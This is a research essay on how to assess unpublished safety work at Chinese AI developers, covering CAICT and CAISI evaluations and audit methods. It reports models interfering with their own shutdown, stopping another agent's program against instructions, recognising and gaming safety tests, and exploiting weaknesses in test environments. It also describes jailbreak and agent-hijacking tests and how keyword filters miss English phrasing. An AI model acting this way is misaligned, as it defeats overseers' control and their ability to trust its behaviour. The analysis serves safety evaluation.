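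The near match between 40 and 39 percent is probably a coincidence, since the models and tests were different. The drop from 39 to 2 percent is more informative. One extra instruction changed the result by more than most models differ from one another, so a tester's choice of wording can make the same developer look careless or careful. Fangcun also ran a long task in which the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. So an instruction doesn't always help, particularly once the model has been working on something else for a while.

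Models also increasingly recognize that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of this to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Concordia often saw the same thing in its shutdown tests and advises caution in interpreting them. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the test as a puzzle and take liberties it would not take with a real system, so the results could overstate or understate its safety.

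Concordia also noticed that V4 Pro sometimes skipped the intended way of solving a problem and searched for the answer directly or exploited weaknesses in the testing environment. DeepSeek's engineers saw much the same during training and responded mainly by locking down the environment. That may do little to change the model's tendency to do this, and a user who runs the model as an agent may encounter the same behaviour without DeepSeek's controls in place.

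In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues that training alone can't keep agents safe and that they need outside monitoring while running. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says that outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than closed ones. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in promoting that argument, but this limited point is correct. If Chinese developers had built strong safeguards into their weights without telling anyone, foreign testers would be well placed to find them.

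### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the ministry think tank, has tested more Chinese models than most outside groups, but its results are hard to use. In July 2025 it released an assessment of 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Z.ai. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model "controllable risk" (its best category), three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. CAICT named the three companies but mostly did not say which model received which rating.

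Some of this information can be inferred from the counts. Only four of the 15 models were rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been at medium or high risk. The counts don't support a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose models could have been among those four or among the worst. A scorecard could therefore use these results to draw a limited conclusion about Alibaba, but not to identify the company that did best.

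CAICT gave more detail in a November 2025 research report, including test-by-test results for the two high-risk models. The report also described a test of DeepSeek's R1 that CAICT ran with Ant Group, the payments company. In 6 percent of cases, the reasoning that R1 writes out before its answer touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to lure it into doing so. These findings mainly concern content safety, although malicious code is closer to frontier risk.

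Participation in the 2026 round is voluntary. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The round includes security tests of coding models, phones with built-in AI and platforms for building models. Companies have little reason to register models they expect to fail, so certificates will tend to go to good performers. A missing certificate may mean that a company did badly or that it never applied, perhaps because it didn't want to spend the time.

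Withholding the names denies some companies credit, but CAICT's published results don't suggest that the missing ones would help them much. The state's own testers rated 11 of the 15 coding models medium risk or worse.

### American government tests

In September 2025 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced CAISI's first major report on Chinese models. The report found that when testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task.

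GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. For the hijacking test, CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid attacks in each. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of attacker's task and hiding place, and none worked. When CAISI used software to keep searching for better attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

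CAISI also sent the model 30 requests that stated a criminal or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or avoiding a company's defences. GLM-5.2 complied with few of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 refused more often than other Chinese models but much less often than American ones. CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail but not for correctness, so this test is better evidence of how well the safeguards work than of how dangerous the model is.

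The safeguards disappeared when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 tasks to carry out. In ten tasks, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and told it to build an attack, and it never refused. Ten is a small number, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about one time in twenty. But a model trained to recognise this kind of work would probably have refused at least once.

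The test conditions favoured the American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no outer filter, because that is how someone hosting them would get them. In the safeguard tests, the American models kept the filters that ordinary customers get. CAISI says that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results. It was otherwise careful to run GLM-5.2 properly, using the compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to serve and reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores as a check.

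For the capability tests, CAISI instead switched off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The results show how much harm a missing safeguard could allow. Anthropic makes Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

| Hacking test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack) | 21.4% | Not available | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
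| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles solved) | 39.3% | 32% (estimate) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Two weeks later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, reported on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, slightly more than in the earlier report. The testers also told K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

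K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes first published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they probably used a hosted version or received the weights early. If they used Moonshot's own service, its filters didn't stop the attacks either. The limits Moonshot announced for K3.1 Pro in October address this weakness.

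CAISI has an interest in the outcome. When NIST published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI is also a main contact for the industry on AI standards. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, so a good test result is unlikely to reassure readers who share that view.

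CAISI's reports on individual models are more measured than Lutnick's statement. It credited GLM-5.2 with better resistance to attacks than other Chinese models, which does not support the case against foreign AI. Its results also broadly agree with those of Concordia, a Chinese group that DeepSeek paid. CAISI (2026) put the April version of V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and Concordia found the August version behind the best models in all five of its risk areas. Political interest may affect which models CAISI tests and how officials describe the results, but it is a poor explanation for findings that Concordia shares.

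### One request, two languages and two ways in

Test conditions strongly affect these comparisons, as one request can illustrate. Suppose a Chinese model has a hosted service like the one DeepSeek described for R1, which uses a list of keywords to select exchanges for a second model to review. A tester asks for help breaking into a hospital's network to steal patient records.

The tester first asks the downloaded model the question in English, with only the model's training to stop it from answering. Suppose it gives usable instructions. That result is accurate for a company in Brazil that runs its own copy, but it understates the developer's safety work because the test ran without the developer's filter.

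A model that answers a harmful request in English might refuse the same request in Chinese. The developer may have written most of its refusal examples in Chinese because the Chinese regulator would test the model in that language. Someone who tested the model only in Chinese would then overestimate the safeguards for English-speaking users. Users can also train the model to stop refusing in Chinese, so CAISI regards its results for open-weight models as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

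The tester then tries the hosted service in Chinese. A word in the question matches the keyword list, the second model checks the exchange, and the service withdraws the answer. The developer deserves credit for this filter. But the tester can't tell whether the model would have refused without it, and people who download the weights don't get it.

The question may get through in English. If the list has the Chinese word for hacking but not the English phrase "break into", the exchange never reaches the second model. The filter would then look useless, although it works well in the language the developer built it for.

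If the question named a Chinese ministry instead of the hospital, the service might block it in either language because the ministry's name is politically sensitive. A tester who counts refusals would record this as a successful safeguard against hacking, even though the filter had reacted to the name.

Several tests have found that outer filters have a large effect. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1, the filter stopped nearly all the unsafe answers. Concordia also found gains for V4 Pro, though smaller ones. It ran all its tests through a programming interface, with and without guardrails, and did not run a downloaded copy, so its results are not quite a comparison of the weights with the service.

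There is less evidence on the effect of language, and the clearest result concerns censorship. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at about the same rate as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The same weights can therefore behave very differently in two languages when the developer cares much more about one of them. This doesn't show that Kimi also refuses to help with weapons more often in Chinese. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives no separate results for Chinese, so some of the missing biology refusals could still appear in Chinese-language tests.

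### The hidden work that would explain these results

The strongest Chinese models do not behave as if their developers had privately tested for frontier risks on a large scale and acted on the results. Such work should have made the models hard to misuse in the ways those tests look for. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight hacking model when it came out, and K3 overtook it a month later. Neither model refused to build attacks. V4 Pro's protections weakened badly under persistent jailbreaks, and without guardrails it interfered with its own shutdown in two cases out of five.

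A released model's behaviour is fairly good evidence against hidden safeguards but much weaker evidence against hidden evaluations, because a developer might have run every test on an assessor's list and still released a model that helps with everything. It might consider refusals nearly pointless in an open-weight model, since users can remove them. It might also regard building exploits as a legitimate service to people who defend networks, as Z.ai did when it promoted GLM-5.3. For example, if V4 Pro's developer found that the model was behind the competition in all five areas, it could reasonably have decided to change nothing.

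Hidden content-safety work explains more of the results. GLM-5.2 refused questions that stated a criminal purpose but cooperated with technical tasks that involved the same skill. Companies preparing for a CAC filing practise on questions and answers, which would tend to produce a model like that. Kimi K2 Thinking's strong censorship in Chinese also suggests a lot of work that an English-language test would miss. American models may have a milder form of GLM-5.2's weakness, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the filing rules caused it.

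The results suggest that Chinese developers do more than minimal safety work. V4 Pro improved considerably between April and August, and GLM-5.2 was difficult to hijack. Z.ai also seems to have paid some attention to biology, since GLM-5.2 refused more biology questions than other Chinese models did. However, in the answers that appear to be Z.ai's, the company did not claim to have run tests that train a model to be dangerous in biology. A team can teach a model to decline questions about pathogens without measuring whether it knows the answers. Such refusal training may be the most common frontier-related work missing from scorecards.

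The largest remaining uncertainty concerns evaluations that did not lead developers to change their models. ChinAI summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, says that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". If researchers do report dangerous results to officials, those reports could be about models that behave no differently from other models.

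## Studies that could measure unseen safety work

If companies often run safety tests without publishing the results, a missing result is weak evidence that no test was run. Nobody has measured how often Chinese developers do this, but several studies could, and some would need no help from the companies or the state.

### What silence proves

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a developer has or hasn't tested its model for help with biological weapons. She searches for evidence of a test and finds nothing. Imagine 200 developers like this one, of which 100 ran the test and 100 didn't (all numbers here are invented). If 10 of the 100 that ran the test published nothing about it, there are 110 silent developers, and the chance that this one ran the test is 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. If 60 published nothing, the chance is 60 in 160, or 37.5 percent.

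Let *p* be the probability before the search that the company ran the test, and *s* the share of companies that run the test but publish nothing about it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the company ran the test is *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*) by Bayes' rule.

| Probability before the search | If 10% of testing companies stay silent | If 25% stay silent | If 60% stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
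| 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 69% | 84% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the silence rate. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure that a company ran a test can search, find nothing and still reasonably believe that it did. Knowing the silence rate therefore wouldn't settle the part of the undercounting argument that comes from different starting estimates.

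The formula also assumes that the assessor never credits a company with a test it hasn't run. If the assessor accepted vague claims from 20 of the 100 untested companies, only 80 of them would be silent. With 60 silent companies that had run the test, the chance that a silent company had run it would rise from 37.5 to 43 percent.

### How often companies keep quiet

To estimate the silence rate, researchers need a source other than companies' own publications that shows which companies did the work. The closest available data come from an annual comparison led by Stanford researchers. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team searched public documents for answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer. Six months later, for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to report on the same 100 questions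 themselves. The 14 that agreed gave previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. This information accounted for 14.2 points of the mean score of 57.9, so an assessor who had not asked the companies would have missed about a quarter of the points they earned.

That share varied widely between companies. New information accounted for roughly half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, while OpenAI's score was only one point higher than in the earlier edition. Much of the new information concerned computing power, data workers and usage policies, and some companies gained points by explaining that they didn't employ outside data workers. Companies may also have withheld other things they had done. The figure is therefore a weak guide to secrecy about weapons tests, and weaker still for China, because 01.AI was the only Chinese company the team approached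 and it did not submit a report.

The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored DeepSeek and Alibaba on information its researchers had to find themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The Chinese companies probably lost some points by not writing reports, but it is hard to say how many, since a company that agrees to write one is likely to be more open to begin with. Meta submitted a report and still ended up in the same low-scoring group of open-weight developers as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

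Researchers could already estimate the silence rate for content safety, which is the share of tested services with no published results. They could draw 100 services at random from the CAC's public list, all of which have been through a security assessment, and count how many have published any test results. If only five had, the silence rate would be 95 percent, and a lack of published results would be almost no evidence that a developer hadn't tested for content safety.

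No list exists of the companies that have run dangerous-capability evaluations. Researchers would have to build one from outside testers' client records, staff interviews, or the dates on reports that companies must publish under laws like California's. The case for hidden work would be stronger if Chinese companies that had run these tests left them undisclosed much more often than American ones did. If the rates were about equal, assessors could fairly treat missing disclosures the same way for both countries.

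Developers that promise to publish their safety work should be less likely to leave it unpublished. If a Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments has not published its promised safety framework, that is therefore stronger evidence that the work was not done than a missing bioweapons test, which nobody promised to publish. Signatories outside China have also failed to publish frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such failures among the twenty signatories worldwide.

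### A bilingual audit

A bilingual audit would measure how much safety work assessors miss by not reading Chinese. Two teams would grade the same companies on the same list of practices, one using only English sources and the other using both Chinese and English sources. If the English team gave a company 8 points out of 30 and the bilingual team gave it 11, the language gap would be 3 points.

The teams should choose the companies by a rule set in advance. A reasonable sample would contain the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis examined, ten smaller ones drawn at random from the CAC's list, and a few companies from other countries where English isn't the main language, such as LG in South Korea and Mistral in France. The second team would then need Korean and French readers. If LG gained as much from a Korean reader as DeepSeek did from a Chinese one, the problem would not be specific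 to China.

Both teams would search each company's technical reports, website, social media accounts, listing documents, and entries in public registers. They would save every page on the same dates, because DeepSeek's policy summary disappeared within a day.

Existing rubrics only partly suit the audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives twelve companies' safety frameworks percentage scores, based partly on how clearly they describe decision-making bodies. Google DeepMind got 10 percent on that point because it referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Most Chinese developers have not published a framework, so they would score zero in either language. The audit needs narrower questions, such as whether the developer tested its latest model for help with cyberattacks before release and reported the result. Sorting these questions into content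 safety, product security and frontier risk would show where the gap is.

The graders should also keep a distinction that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They wrote "None" when they had confirmed that an AI agent lacked a feature and "None found" when they had failed to find information. They found nothing for 227 of 1,350 entries. To avoid missing Chinese products, they consulted two experts on the Chinese industry when choosing which agents to include. The audit needs an English-only team for comparison because consulting experts doesn't by itself show how much they added.

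The people who collect the evidence should not grade it. A translator would put every passage into plain English and remove the names of companies and products, so that graders would not know which company they were judging or which team had found the evidence. Some graders would still recognise a famous model, so the organisers could report how often graders correctly guessed the company when asked.

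The bilingual team might also find more only because it worked harder or searched better. Both teams should therefore get the same number of hours and swap roles halfway through. Everyone would need to read Chinese, but each person would use only English sources for half of the Chinese companies. A third team could work in English with AI tools for searching and translation. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents improved their searches, though people still had to check everything the agents returned. If these tools closed most of the gap between the English-only and bilingual results, other assessors could fix the language problem cheaply.

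Graders disagree even about identical evidence. In the 2023 transparency index, two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 85.2 percent of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67, implying that chance alone would have produced about 55 percent agreement. Raw agreement was almost the same in the 2024 edition, at 85.3 percent. At that rate, two graders answering 30 questions would differ on four or five for each company, which is more than the three-point gap in the example. A gap of that size at one company would therefore be weak evidence, but the same gap averaged over 20 companies would be much stronger, provided the graders settled their disagreements before learning which team had supplied which evidence.

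If the bilingual team found dangerous-capability evaluations at several companies where the English team had found none, then overlooked publications would be a major reason for the low scores. If the bilingual team added points only for content safety, or added no more points than the Korean and French readers did, then the companies would have to have either left their frontier-risk work unpublished or not done it.

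### Estimating what both searches missed

Even the bilingual team will miss some documents. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*, applied this method to medical papers. They searched one diabetes journal for clinical trials, first with a database and then by hand, and estimated from the overlap that the journal contained 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed two.

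Suppose one search for published safety tests finds 40 and another finds 60, with 20 in common (again, invented numbers). The first search found 20 of the 60 tests the second found, or one third. If it also found a third of all published tests, the total is 120. The general formula multiplies the two search totals and divides by the overlap: 40 × 60 / 20 = 120. Together the searches found 80 different tests, so they would have missed about 40.

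The estimate is rough. Spoor and colleagues recommend a correction for small samples, which lowers it from 120 to 118, and their formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 90 to 146. The number still missing could therefore be between 10 and 66.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that finding a test in one doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Searches for Chinese safety work could easily break this assumption. If both teams relied on Concordia AI's newsletter, they would tend to find the same well-known tests, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If one team read only English pages and the other only Chinese ones, they would overlap too little, and the estimate would be too high. In the example, the 80 tests found might be all that exist, and the formula would still give an estimate of 40 missing tests.

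Researchers can check for such dependence by adding a third search. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used hospital records, strongly recommends at least three sources. For Chinese developers, the third could be a page-by-page reading of company social media accounts by someone who had not seen the other results.

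Researchers also have to recognise the same test when it appears twice. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists adequate matching among the method's conditions, along with a fixed population and an equal chance of finding each member. A company might describe the same jailbreak test in an English report and a Chinese post, and counting it twice would inflate the estimate. Both searches should cover the same period so that new tests don't appear between them.

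The method cannot count confidential filings. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows why hard-to-find items make estimates unreliable. Each item found represents itself and similar items that the searches missed. An item with a one-in-two chance of discovery represents two items, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance represents a hundred, so finding a single hard-to-find item can change the total greatly. The paper recommends estimating only the number of items with some minimum chance of discovery. A test that exists only in the CAC's files has no chance of turning up in a public search. If there were 500 such tests, the two searches would still find 40 and 60 tests with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 120.

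The method can therefore measure only published work that is hard to find. A small overlap between the frontier-risk tests found by two searches, confirmed by a third, would suggest that many published tests remain undiscovered. If all three searches found the same few tests, there would probably be few others left to find.

### Three routes to the filings

Legally, the easiest way to learn what is in the filings is for a company to publish its own security assessment with the sensitive parts removed. It could leave out the keywords and test questions but include the risks it tested for, the scores, the dates and any tests it ran beyond those the standard requires. The written rules don't appear to forbid this, but a company might worry about displeasing officials or giving rivals and journalists a list of its model's failures.

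Readers would also have to trust that the company hadn't removed the most important parts. In early 2026, Anthropic dealt with this problem by giving an outside reviewer, METR, the unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received answers to more than two dozen questions, and judged the redactions by four criteria. For another report, on the risk from models automating AI research, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

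METR's sabotage review covered a version of the document dated 11 February and another received on 3 March. METR expected the public report to follow the later version and promised another review if the public report contained changes that affected its opinion. A reviewer of a Chinese filing would similarly need to compare the published text with what the company sent to the CAC.

One company's release would prove little about the others. The companies with the most to show would probably publish first, so if several of them released complete assessments that covered only the standard's 31 risks, the other companies' filings would be unlikely to contain much frontier-risk work. A dated bioweapons test in an old filing, with no public record of it, would be direct proof of hidden work.

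The CAC could instead publish summary statistics, such as the average number of rounds before approval, scores for each kind of risk, and how many filings mention tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. These would cover companies that would never publish anything themselves. If 12 of 40 filings for large general-purpose models contained a bioweapons test, assessors would know they had missed important safety work. If none did, confidential filings could no longer explain the blanks in their assessments, although companies might still have tests they never filed.

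The CAC must protect trade secrets, but it could probably still publish totals that don't identify any company. Because there are only a few leading developers, however, a statistic about the most capable models could reveal which company it describes. Officials might also be reluctant to publish failure rates on political questions, and someone would have to extract comparable figures from reports that each company writes differently. The closest Chinese precedent is CAICT's count of coding models by risk level. CAICT was summarizing tests it had run itself, whereas no outside body has checked a summary of CAC filings.

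A third-party inspection would reveal the most, because inspectors could ask for work that never went into a filing. They could look at dated results, compare them with the released model, and question the people who ran the tests. Companies would first agree on a short list of facts to publish, such as whether a test took place, when, and on which model. METR did something similar in its first review of an Anthropic risk report. According to METR (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this material.

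However, Anthropic had invited METR in and could choose what to share. METR was also reviewing Anthropic's own argument about risk, which takes less work than doing an independent assessment. A Chinese company would have a harder time choosing an inspector. The CAC couldn't simply pass a company's trade secrets to an outsider, so the company would have to share its own copy of the filing. It would probably want official approval before showing the filing to a foreign group, and evidence that its model was good at hacking could strengthen American calls for restrictions. A Chinese inspector would be easier to arrange but might not convince readers abroad.

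A joint team could help with that. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng also sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. The report calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check and compare whether companies keep their safety commitments. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to it. Their involvement suggests that the subject is open for discussion, though it isn't consent to an inspection, and the report says that its conclusions don't represent the position of any institution.

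If inspectors found unpublished evaluations with dates, methods and raw results at several developers, this would confirm that work on frontier risk is undercounted. If they had full access and found only refusal tests and compliance records, those companies would be unlikely to have a large hidden programme.

### Anonymous staff surveys

Researchers could also anonymously survey current and former engineers, asking whether their company had tested a model for particular dangers in the past year, whether the test came before release, and who saw the results. Repeating some of the Future of Life Institute's questions would allow a comparison with Z.ai's official answers. The survey could also ask whether a bad result had ever delayed a release. The responses would provide evidence about safety culture, which the Institute admits its focus on documents may undervalue.

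Staff would need strong protection, especially since the Institute could find no clear whistleblower policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Researchers could have each person toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but researchers can still estimate the total. If 120 of 200 people say yes, about 100 of those answers come from the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who answered honestly, which suggests a true rate of about 20 percent. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, and with 200 respondents the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percent.

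A figure like that describes staff rather than companies. All the honest answers could come from one company, or from several people who had heard about the same test. The survey would therefore need enough responses from each company and should ask about people's jobs, since an engineer who works on video generation may know nothing about a bioweapons test.

The survey should also include questions with known answers. For example, Moonshot published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. If only a third of its model engineers knew about that test, a low number of reports of secret tests at other companies would be weak evidence that none existed. Consistent reports from people at several companies, with matching details of unpublished tests, would suggest that hidden work exists. If enough people knew about the published tests but said there were no others, the more likely explanation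 would be that there was no hidden work, unless a very small group had done it.

### Counting safety jobs and authors

Evaluations require staff, and companies leave some trace of whom they employ. Researchers could use job advertisements, staff profiles and the author lists of technical papers to count the people at each developer who work on frontier risk. They would have to classify people by what they do, since *anquan* in a job title could mean any of the three kinds of work. ByteDance's advertisement for its new safety department is unusually useful because it describes the research the new staff will do.

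Names on a report are weaker evidence. The World Internet Conference lists two contributors from MiniMax and none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, but the MiniMax contributors may work on policy, and DeepSeek's testers may not have taken part. Author lists also omit the people this study is meant to find, whose work the company never publishes. Job advertisements would reveal some of them, but an advertisement shows only that a company wanted to hire someone, and advertisements would miss any outside testers the company pays.

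The count is more useful if researchers compare it with what each company publishes. Suppose a Chinese developer had 30 people testing for dangerous capabilities and published one evaluation a year, while an American company of similar size published ten. The Chinese team would probably be doing a lot of work that outsiders couldn't see. If the developer instead had two such people and a hundred content reviewers, its few published evaluations might be nearly all the testing it had done.
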